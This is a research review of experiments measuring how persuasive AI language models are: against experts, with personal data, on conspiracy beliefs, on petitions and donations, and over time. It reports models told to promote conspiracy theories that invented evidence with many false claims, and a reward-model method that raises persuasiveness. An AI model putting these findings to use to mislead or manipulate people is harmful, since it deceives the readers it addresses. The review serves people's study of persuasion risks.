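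Each comparison is expressed as Hedges' g, the model's advantage over humans in standard deviations, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The average was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an agreement scale with a standard deviation of 26 points, that is an advantage of half a point for models, with an interval from about one point in favor of humans to about two and a half in favor of models.

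The 12 results behind the average differed considerably. The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. They tested whether the language model, the format (written message or dialogue) or the topic explained those differences. None made a clear difference when tested alone, but together in one statistical model they accounted for 82% of the real differences between studies.

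That sounds like a strong result, but the mix of studies makes it hard to interpret. The 12 comparisons fall into only seven combinations:

| Model | Format | Topic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Written message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | Written message | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-3 | Written message | Propaganda | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Written message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Dialogue | Politics | 2 |
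| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Dialogue | Politics | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dialogue | Quiz | 1 |

It is hard to tell whether dialogue helps models more than it helps humans, because no two experiments here differ only in format. Claude was tested only in dialogues and GPT-3 only in written messages. GPT-4 was tested in both, but its dialogues, from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, were all about politics, and its written messages were all about health. If GPT-4 did better in the dialogues, either the format or the topic could be the reason.

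The statistical model gets around this by estimating the difference between health and politics largely from the GPT-3 messages, applying the same difference to GPT-4, and attributing whatever is left to the format. If the difference is not the same for GPT-4, the estimate for dialogue is wrong. The model also fits six numbers to results that fall into only seven combinations, so it could explain most of the variation even if the true cause were something else. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this problem, known as overfitting, may have occurred.

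Some of the estimates look wrong. They imply that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 0.22 SD more persuasive, relative to humans, than the more advanced GPT-4. They also imply that Claude should have been slightly less persuasive than people in the quiz (0.442 − 0.236 − 0.271 = −0.065 SD), but Liu and colleagues found it clearly more persuasive.

One likely cause of such oddities is that the studies used different human competitors and measured different outcomes. Bai and colleagues used amateurs hoping for a bonus, while an earlier study by Chen and other colleagues used a professional campaign ad. The experiments with GPT-3 on vaccination asked people how effective a message seemed, which is easier to influence than their opinion. The statistical model leaves out these differences, and 12 results would hardly be enough to account for them.

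The average is also out of date. It fairly summarizes what researchers had found by spring 2025, but it is a poor guide to what models released since then could do. Hölbling and colleagues ended the search for their meta-analysis in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which date from 2022 or earlier. Almost half of the participants came from Chen's earlier study, which found no significant difference between a Claude model and campaign advertising. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with four newer models in August 2025, all four were more persuasive than the ad.

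## Models compared with expert persuaders, and the role of information

Most of the human persuaders in those studies were amateurs, so the results are a poor guide to how a model would do against professional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems competed with five classes of human persuader. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. The systems ran on leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the three experiments about policy, all of them had instructions to persuade by providing information.

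### Five classes of opponent

The least skilled opponents were 132 ordinary people from Prolific. To find more skilled ones, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 people and kept the 87 most persuasive. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The last group was 43 of the debaters, who came back after coaching.

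The experts had considerable help. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. In each expert class, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The results, in scale points, were:

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
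|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. The 95% confidence interval for each lead extends roughly 1.5 points either way, so each is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

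An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, while the AI scored 13.9 in the same two experiments. These estimates understate how much individuals differ, because the statistical model moves each one towards the average for that class of persuader to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would produce about 16. Persuaders averaged between 8 and 25 conversations each, depending on their class, so the experiments could have missed an exceptional persuader.

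### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the participant's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

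The debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI's result in the same experiment before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it, but about half of the reason the gap shrank was that the AI did slightly worse the second time. (The 4.6 in the table compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies did more to close the gap between it and the debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, some participants talked with an AI limited to the debaters' length and pace. This restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way. Its conversations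 had as many exchanges as the unrestricted AI's, so the number of exchanges does not explain why it was less persuasive.

The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Either way, the AI's lead over experts seems to come from how much it can write during a live conversation, not from better use of a short message. The human persuaders in these experiments could not paste in prepared text, or even type while they waited for a reply. Like Claude's lead in the quiz, this lead would probably shrink against a columnist, who has time to prepare and whose editor sets the same length for everyone. If the result carries over to written messages, which these experiments did not test, a column by one of these models would be about as persuasive as one by a champion debater.

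### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. "Unemployment fell last year" is a checkable claim, while "we owe more to the unemployed" is not. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 0-to-100 scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI seemed to understand them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or model, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

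The idea comes from a larger study by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; the Levers study from here on). It tested which changes to a model make it more persuasive, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

The researchers varied the model's instructions, assigning one of eight at random to each conversation. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques such as telling stories, appealing to the person's own moral values, or drawing out their experiences, as in "deep canvassing". The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 scale points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, though the researchers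 caution that people may use those techniques better than models do.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate highly persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no detectable effect. A more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smaller of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version). Someone with modest resources could therefore build a model as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before. For models that developers had already trained extensively, the method added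 only 0.6 points.

Model size mattered less, with a tenfold increase in training compute associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added about 0.4. By contrast, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and differed only in their later training. A model's persuasiveness thus depends heavily on what its developer and user ask it to do. A model that writes essays on topics it chooses, as Claude Opus 3 did in its newsletter, is not instructed to fill them with evidence for a position, so its essays would probably have smaller effects than those measured in these experiments.

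Changes that made models more persuasive usually also raised their claim density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

### What a correlation cannot prove

The Levers study assigned the instructions at random, so it is good evidence that telling a model to supply information makes it more persuasive. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because the same instruction may also make replies longer, better organized or more expert in tone, and any of these could be the reason instead. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with experts, they found that persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. This is evidence against length as the explanation, but a correlation doesn't establish that the number of claims is the cause.

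The 89% figure is also less conclusive than it sounds, because it describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between participants. A persuader's claim density predicts the effect of any single conversation much less well. In the Levers study, the correlation between claim density and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (a nearly perfect one).

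Persuasiveness was not always proportional to the number of claims. At 0.30 points per claim, cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. One explanation is that each additional claim adds less when there are already many. It is harder to explain why the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI with its 12 claims. Their 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 claims, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. Either each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

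Researchers can get closer to the cause by removing one ingredient at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did so in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In the standard version, participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against it with evidence. Other versions changed a single feature:

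- The researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They asked the AI to inform people instead of persuading them.
- They roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message written for that participant.
- They told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoning.

Only the last change substantially weakened the effect. This is causal evidence that the content of the argument matters more than the chatbot's friendliness or apparent neutrality. But that change removed reasoning along with facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also concerns beliefs about what happened, and evidence may matter more for those than for policy questions, which depend partly on values.

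The shorter replies suggest that the relevance of evidence may matter more than its quantity, although halving the length is a much milder cut than going from 294 words to 55. The single message also worked, so back-and-forth conversation is not always necessary. But each message answered one person's own reasons, and a column cannot do that for all its readers.

### Accuracy

A model under pressure to produce more facts may produce worse ones. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web access to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive, however, tended to make them less accurate:

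| Change | Persuasive effect (scale points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Instructing models to supply facts also made their claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

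The first and third rows could mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, or that false claims are a by-product of a model running short of good evidence and continuing to make claims. The last row favors the by-product explanation, because the model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, inaccurate claims also had no extra persuasive effect across all the conditions once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

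False claims didn't hurt the persuader much either. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants could not look things up at leisure, and no rival was there to point out mistakes.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

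If people can't spot false claims during a conversation, a model might argue for a falsehood as successfully as for the truth. The first large study of AI and conspiracy theories, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), did not test this, because its chatbot always argued against the theories. After 2,190 believers each discussed a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false. The exact figures may have changed, since the researchers have posted a "correction archive" of the study's data, but later experiments have found a similar effect.

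In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. By the researchers' automated fact-check, 91% of the theories were false. The study had no control group, so its figures are raw changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In earlier experiments of this kind, belief hardly changed among people who talked with an AI about something else.

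A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. For both models, chance could explain the difference between the increase and the decrease, so arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average. The model was allowed to invent evidence in both experiments. Participants rated the AI that promoted theories as more informative than the AI that refuted them, and its arguments as stronger.

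When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both directions, stayed at about 12, so the content of the claims mattered as well as their number.

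Checking each fact in a model's newspaper column would therefore weaken a misleading argument, but the argument could still persuade readers. An editor would also have to ask whether the facts supported the conclusion.

Newer models differed widely. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 seldom did as instructed and usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. False claims made up 41% of Claude's claims, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude was the most persuasive of the three and had the lowest proportion of false claims. This fits the finding that falsehoods are not what makes these models persuasive, but three models are too few to establish that on their own.

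Truth did have an advantage in other respects. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. After the researchers disclosed that the AI might have used false information and a second AI rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, few people would receive a correction as prompt or thorough.

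Participants were also reluctant to share a theory that a model had persuaded them to believe. Before and after the conversation, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. A false belief that readers picked up from a model's column might therefore spread less from reader to reader than a correct one, though people may not post in real life the way they say they would.

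### From opinions to actions

The claim-density account is based on evidence about opinions, and it explains actions less well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 UK adults, using a model that tried to get people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate page. The model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation.

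Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, and 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model choose freely among all the techniques. An increase of 16.2 points is still large, so information does help to get signatures.

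Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the earlier experiment. Both estimates are imprecise. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

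An exploratory analysis helps explain the gap between opinions and actions. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A columnist whose readers mostly agree with the column might therefore change few opinions but still get many people to sign or donate. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

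Hackenburg and colleagues drew on this work in their fourth experiment, which compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 human canvassers raised money. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The researchers instructed the model to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. Each participant could donate from a £1 bonus. The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. Slightly more people donated after talking with the model, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

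This is the model's widest margin over professionals, but the conditions favored the model. The canvassers had to type, with the same limits on pasting and preparation as in the other experiments, and the model was not slowed to match their speed.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all their participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions a second time, between five and ten months after their conversations. The table gives the persuasive effect in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals for the later figures:

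| Persuader | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The AI still led the human persuaders by 1.5 points, but its lead had shrunk by nearly three-quarters. The humans' own effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lasting effect is evidence that participants were not just being polite when they first answered.

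Earlier follow-ups are consistent with a gradual decline in persuasive effects. In the Levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because people often hear new arguments about taxes and immigration but seldom hear new evidence about the moon landings.

About four and a half months later, the participants in the charity experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. But the charity already had the money from the first round, and a petition signature likewise counts even if the signer later loses interest. Fading effects therefore limit a persuader who wants to change what people think more than one who needs them to act once.

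It also makes repetition important. A single essay by a model would probably have little effect on its readers' opinions after several months, but a weekly newsletter or a chatbot that people consult every day could renew the effect before it disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations maintain an effect, add to it, or do neither.

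## Whether personalization makes models more persuasive

A chatbot that someone consults every day can learn a good deal about them, and what it learns might help it to persuade them. Personalization means fitting arguments to what is known about the individual, but researchers use the word for several different things. Suppose a model has instructions to argue for a higher minimum wage:

- **Demographic data.** The model knows that the person is a 58-year-old woman who votes Conservative, and it picks arguments that might appeal to such voters.
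- **Personality.** The model knows that she scores low on openness to new experience, so it presents the policy as a return to something familiar.
- **Adapting during a conversation.** She mentions that her brother runs a café and could not afford higher wages, and the model answers that worry.

A model can tailor a single written message to a person's demographic or personality data, but it needs a dialogue to adapt to what the person says. An experiment on one kind of personalization is therefore weak evidence about the others.

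### A debate with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalization based on demographic data in live debates. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Software randomly paired each participant with another participant or with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and assigned each participant a side to defend regardless of their own opinion. Each debate had about ten minutes for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

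In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's instructions told it to use these details "astutely" to choose more convincing arguments. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Odds that the participant ends up agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
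|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debate a human finish at 4 or 5 in agreement with their opponent, the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. An 81.2% increase raises the odds to 0.78, which is a share of 44%. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, far less than "81%" might suggest.

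Salvi and colleagues also report that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). This figure excludes ties, which are likely on a five-step scale. If 40 out of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and the human about 21, so the figure does not mean that GPT-4 won 64% of all debates.

These figures are not persuasive effects in the usual sense, because the experiment had no control group that skipped the debate. Participants also argued against their opponent's position, which may have hardened their own views. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side they had defended.

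Testing whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. It is not enough that, in the table, GPT-4 clearly beat humans with the data and did not clearly beat them without it. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two versions, with a P value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and estimates that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The estimate still favors personalization, but the experiment does not establish that personalization helped.

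The comparison with humans also has weaknesses. Human opponents who received personal data had no extra time to think about how to use it. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the lead of GPT-4 with personal data could have been due to chance. But GPT-4 did not win by writing more, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and the humans wrote longer texts. This limit may be why GPT-4 had no clear lead without personal data, as later models lost much of their lead over expert debaters when researchers limited the length and speed of their replies.

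Personal data hardly changed GPT-4's style, as far as the researchers could measure. They suspect the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they did not test this.

### Tailored messages and what researchers compare them with

Three 2024 studies of written messages produced results that seem to conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. In the simplest, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet, and participants said which they found more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts. The researchers tried the same approach with other traits and products, and with speeches about climate change that appealed to different moral values, such as loyalty or fairness. Matching the message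 to the person had a significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests. Matching ads to people's agreeableness had no reliable effect.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. Participants rated ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their own level of openness to experience. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The effect of matching was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the original ads, and for GPT-3's versions it could have been due to chance.

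Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage. They had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, such as age, occupation and party. Others read a message tailored to traits they did not have, or one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. The effects, in scale points, were:

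| Issue | Correct traits | Wrong traits | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Messages tailored to the correct traits were more persuasive on average than those tailored to the wrong traits, but less persuasive than untailored messages, though chance could explain both differences. On China and NATO, however, tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more traits did not make its messages detectably more persuasive.

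These results suggest why the other two studies looked more favorable to personalization. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in most of their experiments, compared ads that suited a person with ads that did not. As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, that difference can arise because a good match attracts people or because a bad match puts them off. Researchers can separate these explanations only by including an untailored message. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to the wrong traits were about half as persuasive as untailored ones, so researchers who leave out the untailored message could mistake the harm from a bad match for a benefit from a good one.

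Matz and colleagues did include generic ads in their last experiment, with 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, chance could explain the difference. Nobody paid anything, and a holiday gives an advertiser more to tailor than a shoe does. An ad for Rome can promise nightlife to one person and a weekend without plans to another, whereas a political policy is the same for everyone.

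The studies also measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad was, and most of the evidence from Matz and colleagues also consists of such ratings. Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether people supported the policy. Simchon and colleagues defend their choice by citing a meta-analysis in which the two kinds of measure correlated at 0.41. At that correlation, a message could easily impress people without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and opinion change as separate outcomes.

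*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured both ratings and behavior. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read short social media posts for six cancer charities and could donate from a ten-cent bonus. People and GPT-4.5 had written the posts for the participant's own demographic group, a different group or no particular group. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts raised 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

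It is unclear why tailoring helped only in the second experiment. Both experiments used the same posts by GPT-4.5, so better writing by the model cannot be the reason. The human writers were different people and, in the second experiment, wrote for their own demographic group, but the advantage of tailored posts did not differ detectably between the model and the humans. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and rated posts tailored to the wrong group at 4.55. If the experiment had collected only ratings and included no generic posts, tailoring would again have looked useful.

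Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons tailoring might fail. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what members of a group believe, or reduce them to a stereotype that puts them off. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they describe their result as a likely lower bound on how much personalization can help, since they tested one model with one set of instructions.

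### A more precise estimate

The Levers study was far larger and gives a much more precise answer for political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations labeled with participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political details.
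- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose the most promising reply.

Without personalization, the persuasive effect was 8.5 scale points. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) contrasts this estimate with GPT-4's success in the debates and suggests that the difference may come from how researchers personalized the arguments. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different comparisons. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat humans. The Levers estimate compares models with and without personal data, and the debate results for that comparison were uncertain.

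Much of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the debate experiment, in which only about 150 participants debated each version of GPT-4. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, a rough conversion, turns the 48.7% increase in odds into 0.22 SD, with an interval from about zero to 0.45. If ratings in the Levers study had an SD of 26 points, its 0.43-point effect would be about 0.02 SD, which lies within that interval. The debate experiment therefore cannot distinguish a negligible benefit from a considerable one. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues does not resolve this, because only one of the studies they reviewed explicitly tested personalization.

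Another possible explanation for the small gain is poor data. Knowing that someone is 58 and votes Conservative reveals little about what they think of NATO. In practice, a model may have to guess even demographic details from a person's posts, as in one condition of the covert experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview. But the gain was still small when the Levers study gave models participants' own reasons for their opinions. This may be partly because a model that did not receive those reasons in advance could still get them from the participant's first reply.

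### Adapting to what the person says

The Levers estimate therefore measures the value of information that a model has before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting to what the participant says during it. In the same study, conversations had an advantage of roughly three points over written messages. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the participant, but the conversations also lasted nine minutes on average and gave the models more room for facts.

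Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and conversation side by side. In two experiments with about 1,850 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools, GPT-4 tried to change people's opinions in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to information from the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
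- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own and drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind

The researchers predicted that persuasiveness would increase in that order, but all four changed opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear differences between them. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points or more, so they would probably have detected a gain as large as the one from conversation in the Levers study.

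The studies' results may differ because conversation helps persuasion mainly by supplying more information. Argyle and colleagues checked that GPT-4's central arguments were similar across the four conditions, whereas many of the models in the Levers study were instructed to provide facts and evidence. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and issues.

A more basic question is whether a model needs to work out what someone thinks to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behavior in terms of what they believe and want. In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed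 of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead them to choose a different one, so the persuader has to choose what to reveal.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" version, but had to ask or guess in the "hidden" version. The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Their targets were first a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts, then people who played a role with assigned values, and finally people who followed their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time.

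| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

In the hidden version, o3 failed against the bot. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people, o3 asked less than one question per game on average and still succeeded about as often as human persuaders or more often, so it did not need to find out what people thought in order to persuade them.

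People made this easier by volunteering what they wanted to know. They also responded to arguments that the bot ignored, and when two proposals seemed equally good, they went along with the persuader's choice, while the bot kept its original one. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts o3 revealed to people with assigned values in the hidden version would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. These people's choices were never worse for them, by their assigned values, than the bot's would have been, so they were not simply making mistakes.

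Knowing what people wanted may still have helped. When people followed their own values, o3 persuaded 10 of 23 in the hidden version and 17 of 18 in the revealed one. These samples are tiny, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the games, mostly because targets' first choices did not match their stated values. With looser exclusion rules, the difference was no longer significant. The game is also designed so that this knowledge helps. The persuader learns exactly which outcomes matter to the target in the decision at hand, which is far more useful than knowing someone's age or party, and closer to what Binder's deal-making AI would need to know. Newer models may also be better than o3 at asking people what they want.

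### One text for every reader

A column cannot be tailored to each reader, but evidence from political persuasion suggests this makes it only slightly less persuasive. Models in the Levers study kept about 95% of their persuasive effect without personal data. They lost more when a message replaced the conversation, though some of that loss may be due to the message being short, which a longer column could make up for.

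The harm from mismatched messages may be a greater concern for a columnist, because an essay tailored to young, left-wing readers is mismatched for everyone else who reads it. Hackenburg and Margetts's results suggest that a model with a broad audience would do better to make the best general case than to imitate one group's style. The risk of a mismatch is lower in a publication with a narrower readership, because its readers already have something in common.

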